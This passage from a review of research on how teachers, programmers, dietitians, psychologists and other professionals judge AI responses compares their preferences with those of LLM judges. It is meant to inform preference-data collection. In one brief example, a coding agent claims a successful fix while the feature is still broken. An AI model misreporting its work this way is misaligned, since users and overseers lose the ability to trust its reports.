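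These are also stated criteria, and experts could rate every principle as very important without having to choose between them. The median rating was 9 in most areas. The law professors did have to choose, and they tended not to pick answers with more questions and scaffolding. The two results may be compatible, since a student who asks for an explanation of a statute isn't working through an exercise that a direct answer would spoil. Still, teachers who rate guided discovery highly won't necessarily choose it every time.

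The experts disagreed most about emotion. They did not reach agreement on any of the four principles in that area, including those on arousing curiosity and attending to emotional well-being. In the third round, only one of the 17 experts preferred AI that gives emotional support directly. Eight preferred AI that recognises stress and refers the student to a person, and eight thought either could be appropriate, depending on the context. They also disagreed about neutrality. Five wanted AI to convey values actively, three wanted it to stay neutral, and nine thought both approaches were important.

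Autenrieth then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against these views. Each principle became three short scenarios, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. GPT-5.1 chose between every pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, for a total of 102,960 comparisons. Because the model made all of these choices, they add no evidence about educators, despite their number.

GPT-5.1's choices mostly matched the experts' where the experts agreed. It favoured scenarios in which learners discover patterns or ask whose interests something serves, and it rejected sorting students by performance. Its choices were also very consistent, with 22 contradictions in 10,000 randomly chosen sets of three scenarios. Where the experts were divided, it still showed clear preferences. It strongly rejected false balance between views, and it picked scenarios about emotion 60% of the time, more often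 than those in any other area.

That 60% is weaker evidence than it looks. It averages over all three versions of each scenario, so it would also rise if the scenarios that went against the emotional principles were mild. Choosing between two descriptions of teaching is also very different from helping an upset student. But a model could plausibly have a firm preference where educators are split, since preference training can amplify a modest majority. Autenrieth couldn't determine whether GPT-5.1's preferences came from preference training.

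### Why a teacher may mark down a correct solution

Teachers who want students to think for themselves have a reason to reject a response that does the thinking for them. In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference among teachers of the programming language Java. They collected 25 hints for each of four pieces of code written by real beginners who had got stuck. For each piece, four language models wrote 20 hints, using five different prompts per model, and five experienced teachers from the research team wrote the other five. Another 35 teachers compared the hints in pairs, imagining a student aged 16 to 18 who had asked for help, and the researchers turned their choices into rankings. The language models are long out of date, but the rankings still show what the teachers liked.

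One student wrote a method to check whether a word reads the same backwards. The loop condition was wrong, so the loop never ran for most words. The code also compared two pieces of text with an operator that, in Java, checks whether they are the same object in memory. The top-ranked hint pointed out both faults, explained what the code was doing, and included a question about whether the student had intended this. It also mentioned capital letters. The bottom-ranked hint gave the correct fix for both faults and suggested a more efficient way to build the text.

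The bottom-ranked hint offered more debugging help, and a developer with a deadline might well have chosen it. For a beginner, however, finding the repair is the exercise, and the hint left very little of it to do. It was also shorter and brought in a side issue, so this one case can't show which feature the teachers disliked. For the full set of 100 hints, Brown and colleagues estimated how much each feature mattered by measuring how much worse their predictions of the rankings became without it:

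| Feature of the hint | Importance | Effect on rank, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 23.9 | Hints of 80 to 160 words ranked 4 to 5 places higher |
| Reading level | 17.9 | Hints too hard for a 13-year-old ranked about 5 places lower |
| Suggests a different approach | 10.7 | About 2 places lower |
| Comments on the student's own code | 5.6 | About 2 places higher |
| Contains an error | 5.5 | Not reported |
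| States exactly what to change | 0.5 | Little or none |
| Explains a general rule | −0.7 | None |

Length and reading level mattered much more to teachers than any of the teaching features. Stating exactly what to change had almost no importance, but teachers seem to have minded a fix less when it came with an account of what was wrong. Hints that commented on the student's code had a two-place advantage. Only 14 of the 100 hints lacked such comments, and 13 of those told the student exactly what to change, so the advantage is close to being a two-place penalty for giving the fix without any guidance.

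The finding about different approaches rests on only nine hints. Most hints gave only guidance, so the teachers had few chances to show how much they valued the alternatives. Teachers may also care more about correctness than the low importance of errors suggests. Most of the errors were subtle, such as a suggested comparison that could never succeed because it mixed two types of data, and some teachers may have missed them.

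In a survey afterwards, 19 of 35 teachers said they wanted a hint rather than a solution. Research on learning gives this preference some support. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) cites work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues on beginners with access to AI. These beginners most often got the whole solution with a single prompt, an approach associated with worse results on a later test. Students who wrote some of the code themselves showed more positive trends.

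Students don't always want the solution either. Brown and colleagues mention a study by Denny and colleagues in which students using an AI assistant preferred guidance to being told the final answer. They also report that students liked CodeHelp, another early assistant, partly because it didn't give the answer away.

Teachers do accept some code, though. In the course that Van Mullem and colleagues studied, an expert wrote model answers that never revealed a full algorithm or a complete program. When one student had converted some angles but forgotten to store the results, the expert's answer included the one-line correction, which removed the obstacle without completing the assignment. Whether a teacher marks down a correct solution probably depends on how much of the student's task it does.

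### More content, or better-chosen content?

An answer can lose a point for being more comprehensive, as happened with the same student's question. The program was meant to calculate the distance between two points on the globe, and the student couldn't see why the results were wrong. A language model's answer explained that the student hadn't stored the converted angles, and added that the program should round the final distance instead of cutting off the decimals. The expert gave this answer 4 out of 5 and cited the extra remark, even though the assignment asked for rounding and the remark therefore pointed to a second real fault.

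The scale was designed so that extra material could lower a score as much as missing material. An answer scored 5 if it covered everything in the expert's reference answer, 4 if it added or left out a detail, 3 if it added a few details or missed one significant step, and 2 if it was too wordy or missed several key points.

Van Mullem and colleagues had a single expert write the reference answers to all 170 student questions in their test. These answers reflect one expert's idea of a good answer, and other teachers might not take marks off for the same things. The researchers then used an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person, to compare other answers with the expert's. In a check on 100 answers, the LLM judge's score matched the expert's exactly 55% of the time and was within one point 92% of the time.

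Terse answers also scored badly by this measure. The replies that teachers had actually sent during the course averaged 2.9 out of 5, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.3. The teachers had answered only 134 of the 170 questions, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Van Mullem and colleagues suggest that the teachers gave less detail because they were short of time.

The Java teachers also disliked both very long and very short hints. In the survey, 22 of 35 asked for concise hints, but very short hints did particularly badly in the rankings. Six teachers disliked hints that addressed many errors at once. Long hints may have ranked lower partly because the teachers worked quickly. They took about 36 seconds to judge a pair of hints totaling 300 words, which would take about 76 seconds to read at a normal speed. Brown and colleagues point out that a teacher can reasonably reject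 a long hint without reading it, on the grounds that the student wouldn't read it either.

To educators, "comprehensive" seems mainly to mean that a response covers the points a particular student needs. The law professors' choices suggest that educators will accept a longer response to get that coverage. Extra points help only if the student can use them now. Otherwise they appear to count against the response, at least for beginners in programming. A single score for comprehensiveness can't capture this, so raters would need to record separately how many of the necessary points a response covers and how much else it adds. Someone who knows the student's situation would have to decide which points are necessary.

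Educators' choice of content also depends on who the student is. The Java teachers favoured hints that a 13-year-old could read, while the law professors, choosing for postgraduate students, tended to favour harder text. If one reward model were trained on both groups' choices without information about the student, the groups' opposite preferences on readability would partly cancel out.

LLM judges are a risky substitute for people in rating educational feedback, because they may overrate detail. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2026) compared the ratings of six language models with those of 321 first-year high-school students in Japan. The students answered multiple-choice biology questions and rated AI feedback on their answers for qualities such as clarity. Some of the feedback gave indirect hints, some aimed to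 cover all the necessary information, and some introduced university-level material. The language models tended to overrate feedback that was highly detailed or full of symbols.

The models were much better at predicting which kinds of feedback the students would like as a group than at predicting one student's ratings. When GPT-5 had no information about the students, its average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with theirs. For individual students, the correlations were around 0.1 for many models. Showing the models examples of the student's earlier ratings raised this to 0.48 at best.

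Students don't always prefer the responses that help them learn, and an LLM judge might agree with teachers while disagreeing with students. Salinas and colleagues found that Llama-4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor agreed with the majority of the others. However, they tested it on short answers, which would rarely reveal a preference for too much detail. A developer who used an LLM judge to select longer teaching responses could end up rewarding extra detail that teachers and students don't want.

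### What teachers want for themselves

All these teachers and professors were choosing or writing something for a student. A teacher who is marking work or planning a lesson probably wants something else. Someone marking thirty programs needs to know every fault and have a correct solution to compare with, so a hint that holds back the answer is of little use. Several approaches to a problem could help in a lesson plan, although the Java teachers rated hints lower for including them. These are guesses, because none of the studies measured what teachers want when marking or planning.

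The nearest case is a tool that Van Mullem and colleagues built into Dodona, the online platform for their course, to draft replies for teachers. A language model writes a draft, and a teacher checks and edits it before the student sees it. The researchers preferred this to sending generated answers straight to students, along with any mistakes, as earlier assistants such as CodeHelp and CodeAid did. The expert's model answers for the course had two parts, a blunt summary of the fault and a more guarded answer for the student. A draft with both parts would let the teacher check the diagnosis quickly and still send the student only a hint.

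A teacher may reject a complete solution when the response is for a student but choose the same solution when it is for their own use in marking. To make the choice interpretable, a preference pair therefore has to record who will use the response as well as the annotator's profession.

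## What do programmers look for in a response?

Programmers usually choose a response for their own use, and they seem to want one that fits their particular problem and code. This somewhat supports the claim that they favour specificity, though the evidence compares them with LLM judges, not teachers. The claim about debugging help is harder to assess. Programmers often ask for it and object when a fix fails, but little evidence shows which kind of help they prefer when both responses work.

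### Choices in three coding settings

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares people's choices between pieces of AI-written code with those of eleven LLM judges and two reward models. It uses about 500 preference pairs from each of three settings. In code completion, a developer typing in an editor sees two suggestions and picks one to insert. These pairs came from Copilot Arena, an extension for the editor VS Code. In an instructed edit, the developer highlights existing code and writes what should change. These pairs came from a collection called EDIT-Bench. In chat, a person types a request and gets two full replies. These pairs came from Arena, whose voters can have any job, so some of these "developers" may be students or hobbyists.

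Mittal and colleagues kept only completion pairs where the developer had accepted the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without reading the second. This leaves out every developer who was satisfied with the first suggestion. From the chats, they kept single exchanges in which both replies contained code and dropped requests for an explanation, so the chat results show how much people want explanation when they have asked for code.

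To find out what might explain the choices, Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4o describe how the responses in sample pairs differed. Three engineers also explained their choices on 30 pairs from each setting. A language model merged these descriptions into ten qualities per setting, called rubric items. GPT-5.1 then compared the responses in every pair on each quality. It scored the pair 1 if response A had more of the quality, −1 if B had more, and 0 if it found no difference or if its answer depended on which response came first.

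These scores went into a weighted-sum model of choice like the one introduced earlier. Fitting it to the developers' choices gives one weight β_i for each quality, and fitting it to each judge's choices gives another. The result of interest is the gap between them:

gap_i = β_i(judge) − β_i(developers)

When one response has more of a quality and the two are otherwise equal, the judge's odds of choosing it are e^gap times the developers' odds. GPT-5's gap on functional alignment in completions was 0.574, so its odds are about 1.8 times the developers'. Where developers would split evenly, GPT-5 would pick the more functionally aligned completion 64% of the time.

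These are the main statistically significant gaps for individual judges. A negative gap means the judge gave the quality less weight than developers did.

| Setting | Quality | What more of it means | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicitness and clarity | Code that explains itself | −0.50 to −0.92 (five judges) |
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | Code that matches the expected behaviour | +0.52 to +0.69 (four judges) |
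| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | A solution that draws on knowledge of the field, not a generic one | −0.63 to −0.74 (three judges) |
| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | A fuller explanation of the code | +0.28 to +0.36 (four judges) |
| Chat | Completeness and precision | A thorough reply | +0.94 (one judge), −0.39 and −0.61 (two judges) |
| Edit | Explicitness and clarity | Clear names and documentation | −0.43 and −0.53 (two judges), +0.49 (one judge) |

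The result for domain-specific detail comes closest to the claim about specificity. Three judges had only about half the developers' odds of choosing the more domain-specific reply. The match isn't exact because this rubric item also rewards creativity, and a creative solution need not be tied to the details of the request. Some judges favored complete replies more than developers did and others favored them less, so the gaps don't suggest that developers care unusually much or little about completeness.

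The gaps also don't show the developers' own weights. Mittal and colleagues summarise the chat result as judges preferring longer explanations and humans preferring shorter ones, but the gap would look the same if developers liked long explanations, only less than the judges did.

The completion result also does not show that developers tolerate broken code, because GPT-5.1 scored functional alignment by reading the code, without running it. In one example, a function counts how many earlier days in a row had a stock price no higher than today's. One completion set the first day's result explicitly before its loop, and the other handled that day inside the loop. GPT-5.1 rated the explicit version as clearer and the other as closer to the expected logic. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of the eight judges with a stable verdict chose the other.

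Some of the gaps are probably due to chance. Thirteen judges, ten qualities and three settings make 390 comparisons, of which about 20 would be significant at the 5% level even if no judge differed from the developers. Mittal and colleagues found 35. Only six of these were in edits, about as many as chance would produce. The test for individual judges also treated the developers' weights as exact, although they were estimated from only 500 choices per setting. An error in a developer weight would make every judge appear biased in the same direction, so agreement among several judges is weaker evidence of a real gap than it would be if the weights were exact.

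### Why the setting changes what developers choose

Compared with LLM judges, developers appear to want more clarity in completions and less in chats. But the two rubric items measure different things. In completions, GPT-5.1 scored how easy the code was to follow, for instance whether a variable was called "user_count" or "uc". In chats, it scored how fully the reply explained the code. A preference for readable code with little prose around it would produce both results.

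Developers also use completions, chat replies and edits differently. A completion goes straight into a file that the developer may have to maintain, and it comes with no explanation, so any clarity has to be in the code. The median chat reply was about fifty times as long as the median completion, and the developer has to read through it to find the useful part, so extra explanation takes more of their time in a chat. An edit changes existing code for a purpose the developer has stated. Mittal and colleagues suggest that judges mostly check whether an edit follows the instruction, while developers also want the resulting code to be clearer. This is plausible, but their evidence on edits is weaker than their evidence on completions or chat.

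A developer choosing a completion also knows how the team names its variables and which parts of the project will use the new code. A judge gets only the file, so it may rely on what it can assess from that, such as whether the logic looks consistent.

Finally, the options differed far more in chat than in the other settings. Two competing completions typically differed by five lines, two edits by nine, and the code in two chat replies by 123. Completions that differ by five lines can hardly differ much in their knowledge of a field, so choices between them would rarely reveal a preference for domain-specific detail. The people may have differed too, since the pairs were collected separately. The results are therefore compatible with developers having stable tastes that lead to different choices in different settings.

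### Style when both versions work

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, tried to study style separately from correctness. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python snippets in which both snippets solve the same problem but differ on one of four axes. They measured commenting as the share of lines that are comments, and modularity as the number of separate functions and modules per line of code. Complexity is how fast running time and memory use grow with input size. Readability combines features such as line length and the number of loops into one score.

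For each pair, three of the 73 experts said which snippet they would choose in their daily work. The experts had a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science. They answered on a six-point scale from 0 (strong preference for snippet A) to 5 (strong preference for snippet B), with no neutral option.

The experts did not share a common style. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, ranging from 1.49 for readability to 1.93 for commenting. Two people picking numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. One pair consisted of two snippets that generate Fibonacci numbers, one with minimal comments and the other with extensive comments. One expert strongly preferred the extensive comments, while the other two clearly preferred the minimal ones. Each expert may have a firm personal taste, so the disagreement doesn't mean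 that they answered at random, but a single score for "good commenting" would fit few of them.

The snippets in each pair also differ in more ways than the definitions suggest. A small language model wrote the heavily commented versions, and in the Fibonacci example many of the added comments just restate the next line. An expert who rejected that version may dislike redundant comments rather than comments in general. On a pair meant to test complexity, one expert justified their choice by saying that the snippet's comments were more precise. The experts also saw a label, such as "use minimal commenting", above each snippet, so their ratings may partly reflect a general opinion about comments rather than a reaction to the code.

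Mokhova and colleagues then gave the same task to five language models. Most of the models chose almost exclusively from the ends of the scale, whereas the experts' ratings were more balanced. The exception was a small version of GPT-5. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between its ratings and the experts' was 0.12, compared with 0.28 to 0.72 for the other models (zero means two distributions are identical). But it gave its mild and strong ratings to different pairs than the experts did. For a typical pair, its rating was 1.85 points from the experts' average, the second-largest distance among the five models.

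Developers who use a language model in place of experts could therefore get labels that exaggerate how strongly people feel about style. Matching the overall spread of ratings, as GPT-5 did, isn't enough to fix this. Developers also can't rely on a model's description of what it prefers. When Mokhova and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose between two styles described in words and then between two snippets in those styles, its choices matched only about 25% of the time.

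### When a model explains a fault

Evidence on debugging is thinner than evidence on style. It consists mostly of logs, interviews and observations of developers at work, and hardly any of it comes from programmers choosing between two answers to the same problem.

Programmers do want this kind of help. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, which are language models that can search a codebase, edit files and run commands. Debugging accounted for 12.1% of the developers' prompts, the same share as requests for new code, and requests to understand existing code or behaviour accounted for 18.2%. A language model assigned these categories, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that programmers often ask for explanations.

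*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how much explanation helps people fix an error. In the experiment, 103 people with Python experience each had three attempts to repair one of four short faulty programs, and hidden tests checked the repairs. Some saw Python's standard error message. Others saw a language model's rewrite of it, either a concise message with a hint towards the repair or a longer one that also explained the likely cause and how to reason about it.

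The 65 more skilled participants rated the concise rewrite as easier to deal with than the standard message, and they found the longer rewrite wordier. The program was repaired by 15 of 22 participants with the standard message, 18 of 22 with the concise rewrite and 19 of 21 with the longer one. None of the differences in repair rates was statistically significant, and the two rewrites differed by only one successful repair. The experiment therefore can't show that either rewrite helps, but it gives no reason to think that the message people liked best was also the most useful.

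The rewrites may have helped most where they located the fault. For one of the four programs, the standard message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewrites identified the right one. Two of six skilled participants repaired that program with the standard message, compared with nine of eleven who saw a rewrite. These numbers are very small, and the participants were not necessarily professional programmers. Still, people who can write the repair themselves probably benefit most from help locating the fault.

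In real projects, developers don't always accept that an agent has found a fault in their code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' replies to comments that agents had left on their code. Some developers denied that there was a bug or pointed out that the code already handled the problem. Others made the suggested change, postponed it, or told the agent to make it. A developer who postpones a change may still think the explanation was excellent, so their reply is a poor substitute for a preference label.

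### When a model supplies a repair

A developer can also reject a fix for its style and still use the idea. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) includes interviews with nine Google developers who had used FlowAgent, a tool that suggests fixes for failing tests. Three said it sometimes suggested irrelevant or wrong fixes. Several said they sometimes looked at a fix and then typed a slightly different version themselves, because it didn't quite match their coding style. A log of accepted fixes would record these as rejections, even though the diagnosis was useful.

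Developers may also object to a bug fix that works but changes code they didn't expect it to change. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) found that language models were better at writing a solution from scratch than at fixing a bug with minimal changes, especially when a person's own fix was very small. When the prompt required changing as few lines as possible, the model kept more of the original code but solved fewer problems.

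Public projects offer far more data, because agents propose changes there as pull requests, which maintainers can merge or close. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that maintainers closed 46% of 3,225 bug fixes from four agents without merging them. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 306 rejected fixes to look for why each was rejected.

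About half of the sample, 151 fixes, had no clear reason for rejection. Another 53 had expired through inactivity, and in 23 cases the agent itself had failed. Only 51 cases in total, or one in six, concerned the fix itself. In 41 of these, the fix was wrong or incomplete, broke something, or failed the project's automatic checks. In eight, developers had solved the problem another way, and in two the agent had misunderstood the requirements. Some of the 151 unexplained rejections could be due to objections to style, since maintainers may not bother to explain them.

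Acceptance also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers fixes for slow code, found that maintainers of software libraries and content projects accepted 84–87% of fixes from OpenAI's agent Codex. Maintainers of programming languages accepted 56%. They may have stricter standards, or their bugs may be harder to fix. Merged and rejected fixes are not preference pairs, because each maintainer judged a single fix for a problem and could have rejected it for many reasons.

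### What developers ask next

Developers often push back on an agent's work. In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. In one session, the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. The 46% figure covers all kinds of requests, not only debugging. It comes from early adopters of one logging tool and excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned.

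Users often stepped in before the agent had changed anything. In turns that users interrupted, 14.7% of the agents' last actions were moving from a finished plan to carrying it out, compared with 0.1% of all actions. Developers may find it easier to correct a plan than a finished repair. They also check finished work. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who worked with an agent in the editor Cursor reviewed its changes or explanations after 75% of its responses. Some wanted more help with locating faults, debugging and testing.

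An agent could avoid some corrections by asking a question first, but Claude Code did so in only about 3% of turns. *RealSWE* (2026) suggests that for a bug fix, the most important missing information is what the program should do instead. A developer may forget to mention this because it seems obvious. *Asking What Matters* (2026) compared questions whose answers were in the original problem report with questions whose answers weren't. The first kind more often pointed to something the user could inspect, such as a log, a warning or a file.

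More questions aren't always better. *CONTRA* (2026) cites earlier work on the drawbacks of excessive questioning, such as asking for something the developer has already explained. None of this evidence shows how many questions programmers would accept, or whether they would prefer a question to a repair based on a reasonable guess. Testing that preference would require programmers to choose between the two.

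### What running the code can and can't settle

A program can check some qualities of a response, while others need a person's judgement. Most questions about a response to a coding request have a part of each kind:

| Question | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the repair work? | Whether the failing test now passes and the other tests still do | Whether the tests capture what the developer wanted |
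| Is the code efficient? | Running time and memory use | Whether extra speed is worth code that is harder to read |
| Is the change small enough? | How many lines changed | Whether the developer welcomes the additional changes |
| Is the code well commented? | The share of lines that are comments | Whether the comments help the reader |
| Does the response explain the fault? | Whether it names the faulty line, where that is known | Whether the explanation is clear and the right length |
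| Should the model ask first? | How often it asks | Whether the answer is worth the interruption |

Developers of language models need preference data mainly for the last column. For the middle column, running the code gives better evidence, because people can overlook errors and may like messages that don't help them. Moraru and colleagues could check repairs with tests, but they had to ask people whether a message felt clear. A preference vote doesn't separate whether a repair works from whether a message feels clear.

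Tests can screen out responses that don't work, so that people vote only on pairs in which both do, as in the design for comparing professions. Their votes can then show how they trade off measurable qualities. A program can establish that one solution runs twice as fast as another and has three times as many lines, but not which one a developer should want. Training should also still require responses to pass the tests, because a reward for small changes alone could make repairs less likely to work, as *Large Language Models for Programming* found when prompts asked for small changes.

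Running code can't always establish whether it is correct. A completion may be part of a function the developer hasn't finished, so there is nothing to run yet. Many requests come without tests, and even good tests can miss a fault. In those cases, a programmer's view of whether the code is correct may be the best evidence available and is worth recording separately from which response they prefer.

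For debugging, the most useful preference pairs would contain two responses whose fixes pass the same tests, but which differ in how much explanation they include, how much code they change or whether they begin with a question. Programmers' choices would then show what they value besides a working fix.

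## What do clinicians, lawyers and other practitioners look for?

Practitioners outside teaching and programming also seem to judge a response partly by how it will help the person who receives it. Dietitians and clinical psychologists choosing answers for clients wanted accuracy and plain wording, and like the programming teachers, they were wary of unnecessary detail. Criteria written by lawyers and finance professionals require much more content, but they are for long and difficult questions. Dietitians and psychologists gave somewhat different reasons for their choices, but each group judged answers to questions from its own field, so this is weak evidence that they would disagree about the same answer.

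### Dietitians and psychologists explain their choices

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians, with about 10 years of experience on average, and ten clinical psychologists, with about 15. Each group compared 25 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair written by GPT-4o and the other by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The dietitians' questions covered managing diseases, eating habits, allergies and the merits of particular foods, and the psychologists' covered conditions such as anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and autism.

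The experts chose the better response overall, then answered two narrower questions, such as which response was more accurate or more personal, and briefly explained each answer. Szymanski and colleagues sorted these explanations into themes but didn't count them, so we know what the experts cared about but not how often each theme came up.

Dietitians and psychologists both prioritized accuracy. One dietitian objected to a response that didn't warn someone with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. One psychologist called a response harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. Both groups also liked responses that used simple language, had a supportive tone and referred people to a professional for individual advice.

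The professions differed more in the kind of help they wanted. Dietitians favoured practical, specific responses, with exact foods or nutrient recommendations and advice that accounted for a client's allergies, health conditions and culture. Psychologists put more emphasis on emotional support. They favoured responses that acknowledged how the person felt, offered hope and suggested coping strategies step by step.

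The questionnaire probably contributed to this difference. Some of the narrower questions for psychologists were about which response showed more empathy, better understood the patient's feelings or used more encouraging language. None of the questions for dietitians mentioned feelings, and several were about nutrients, allergens or dietary guidelines. The experts explained their answers to these questions too, so the psychologists may have made some of their remarks about empathy only because they were asked about it.

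The qualities professionals value in a response also depend on its subject. A dietitian would presumably want a reply to someone in despair to be kind, and a psychologist would presumably want a meal plan to include specific meals. A fairer comparison would have both professions judge the same answers to questions about conditions they both treat, such as eating disorders.

Like the teachers, the experts valued extra material when the client could use it. One psychologist praised a response for being short, because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another preferred the more thorough of two responses because it explained how cognitive behavioural therapy can change a person's reaction to anxiety. Some dietitians liked a full account of a diet's benefits and drawbacks.

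### What changed when the judge played an expert

Szymanski and colleagues also gave the pairs and questions to GPT-4 to see whether an LLM judge could stand in for the experts. They tested it with ordinary instructions and with instructions to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist (an expert persona). The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts.

| Question | Psychologists, ordinary judge | Psychologists, expert persona | Dietitians, ordinary judge | Dietitians, expert persona |
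|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 60% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| Clarity | 70% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Educational context | 60% | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Personalisation | 67% | 67% | 56% | 44% |
| Professional standards | 64% | 73% | 80% | 80% |

Experts agreed with each other on the overall choice 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. Even with the persona, the judge's rate of agreement with experts was 7 or 8 percentage points lower. Some of that agreement may come from pairs that were easy to judge, since one response in every pair came from a stronger model.

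The persona seems to have helped a little with the overall choice, but the evidence is very weak. All the overall figures are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with counting each of the 25 pairs once. If so, the persona increased agreement by only one pair in each field. The figures for the narrower questions look like fractions out of nine, ten or eleven, so the fall in agreement with psychologists about clarity would come from only three questions. Averaged over the five narrower rows, agreement fell slightly with the persona, from about 60% to 59% for dietitians and from 68% to 66% for psychologists.

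Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the persona made the judge favour technical wording, which psychologists thought could confuse clients. The judge's explanations partly fit this. It often treated a more detailed response as a clearer one, while the experts associated clarity with simple language and good organisation. It also overlooked some advice that experts considered harmful. But with so few questions, the drop may be due to chance.

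Lay people agreed with the judge more than the experts did. Szymanski and colleagues asked ten lay users in each field to choose the better response overall, and their choices matched the ordinary judge's 80% of the time in both fields. Agreement fell to 76% when the judge used the expert persona. The researchers think lay users agreed more than experts because developers train language models mostly on lay people's preferences, so the models end up sharing them.

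This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Lay users and GPT-4 may also have overlooked the same errors, in which case the experts differed in what they noticed and not necessarily in what they valued. Szymanski and colleagues report that the gap between lay users and experts is highly significant, but 16 agreements out of 25 and 20 out of 25 could easily differ by chance. Their test presumably counted each person's votes separately, which would make the gap look more certain than it is.

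GPT-4 and the models that wrote the responses are now several generations old. A current judge might detect harmful advice that GPT-4 missed, and current responses might contain less of it. The experts' reasons will probably stay relevant longer than the agreement figures, though ten people can't represent a whole profession.

### Criteria written before and after seeing responses

A companion study, *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), interviewed five dietitians and five secondary-school mathematics teachers. Before seeing any responses, each expert wrote criteria for three scenarios in their field. The dietitians considered a breakfast cereal for someone managing their blood sugar, weight-loss diets, and food for a person with Crohn's disease. The teachers considered a request for hints, feedback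 on a student's answer, and an explanation of an algebra concept.

Participants first wrote criteria from the prompt alone. They then read responses from three language models and could revise or add criteria. Lay users who had consulted a dietitian or a tutor did the same, and so did GPT-4o.

The experts' criteria were more precise than those from lay users and GPT-4o, and drew on knowledge that the others' criteria didn't show. One dietitian wanted the response to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user asked for foods high in fibre, and GPT-4o's criterion was only that the explanation include possible substitutes. For Crohn's disease, all the dietitians named kinds of food to avoid, such as those containing lactose. The criteria from lay users and GPT-4o mostly called for advice on which foods would prevent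 flare-ups, without naming the foods.

Three of the five dietitians wanted the model to ask for more detail about the person's weight-loss goals. One dietitian wanted it to state outright that the cereal was a poor choice for managing blood sugar, whereas GPT-4o's criterion was that the evaluation should seem balanced. The mathematics teachers wanted reasons as well as steps. For example, one wanted the response to explain why a problem required adding two speeds together.

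Lay users paid more attention to presentation. In nutrition, they asked for bullet points, short responses and a summary in everyday language. In mathematics, they asked for diagrams, which none of the teachers mentioned. They could judge what would help them read an answer but were less able to say what a correct answer should contain.

GPT-4o mostly turned words from the prompt into general criteria, but it was the only participant to list suitability for the student's grade level as a criterion for the mathematics responses. The teachers may have taken this for granted. The Java teachers' choices, by contrast, depended heavily on reading level, so a quality can strongly affect people's choices even if it never appears among the stated criteria.

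After reading the responses, participants rarely changed their original criteria but often added new ones. Dietitians added criteria about headings, bullet points and missing information, such as allergens in the cereal. Teachers added criteria about how to display equations and about giving hints, probably because the models had often supplied full answers.

Only the nutrition counts support Szymanski and colleagues' conclusion that experts wrote more criteria than lay users. Over the three scenarios, dietitians averaged 22 criteria at the first stage and 26 at the second, while lay users averaged 21 at both. Mathematics teachers averaged 14 and then 19, slightly fewer than the lay users' 15 and 20.

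When someone adds a criterion only after reading the responses, it may be a real priority they had forgotten to mention, or it may be a reaction to something in the responses. Some lay users and GPT-4o added a criterion about staying hydrated after a response mentioned it. Asking people for criteria in advance avoids this influence but misses qualities they notice only when responses differ in them. Data collectors therefore have reason to ask both before and after people read the responses.

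### What professionals put in a rubric

Since 2025, researchers have collected expert criteria on a much larger scale as rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response to a particular task. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. All the lawyers had a law degree, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience.

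Each criterion describes something a grader can mark as present or absent, and is worth between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero. Criteria worth 8 to 10 points describe what a response needs to answer the question, while those worth 1 to 3 points describe optional improvements. Negative points apply to faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code irrelevant to the case.

Akyürek and colleagues worked with experts to sort the criteria into categories. Four are common to both fields: practical utility, handling uncertainty, supplemental insight and following instructions. The others show what each profession considers distinctive about a good answer:

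| Concern | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | States the right law for the jurisdiction and applies it properly to the facts | Gets the figures, facts and financial principles right |
| Procedure | Respects deadlines, required documents and local rules | Shows formulas, steps and sources so that another professional can check the work |
| Risk | Gives necessary disclaimers and avoids unauthorised legal practice | Points out financial and regulatory risks |

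These categories suggest that lawyers and finance professionals both value specificity. For instance, applying the law to a client's facts ties the answer to that case. Handling uncertainty includes stating assumptions and considering alternative scenarios, which is close to critical analysis. In finance, showing the work lets a colleague analyze the response critically, even if the response contains no critical analysis itself.

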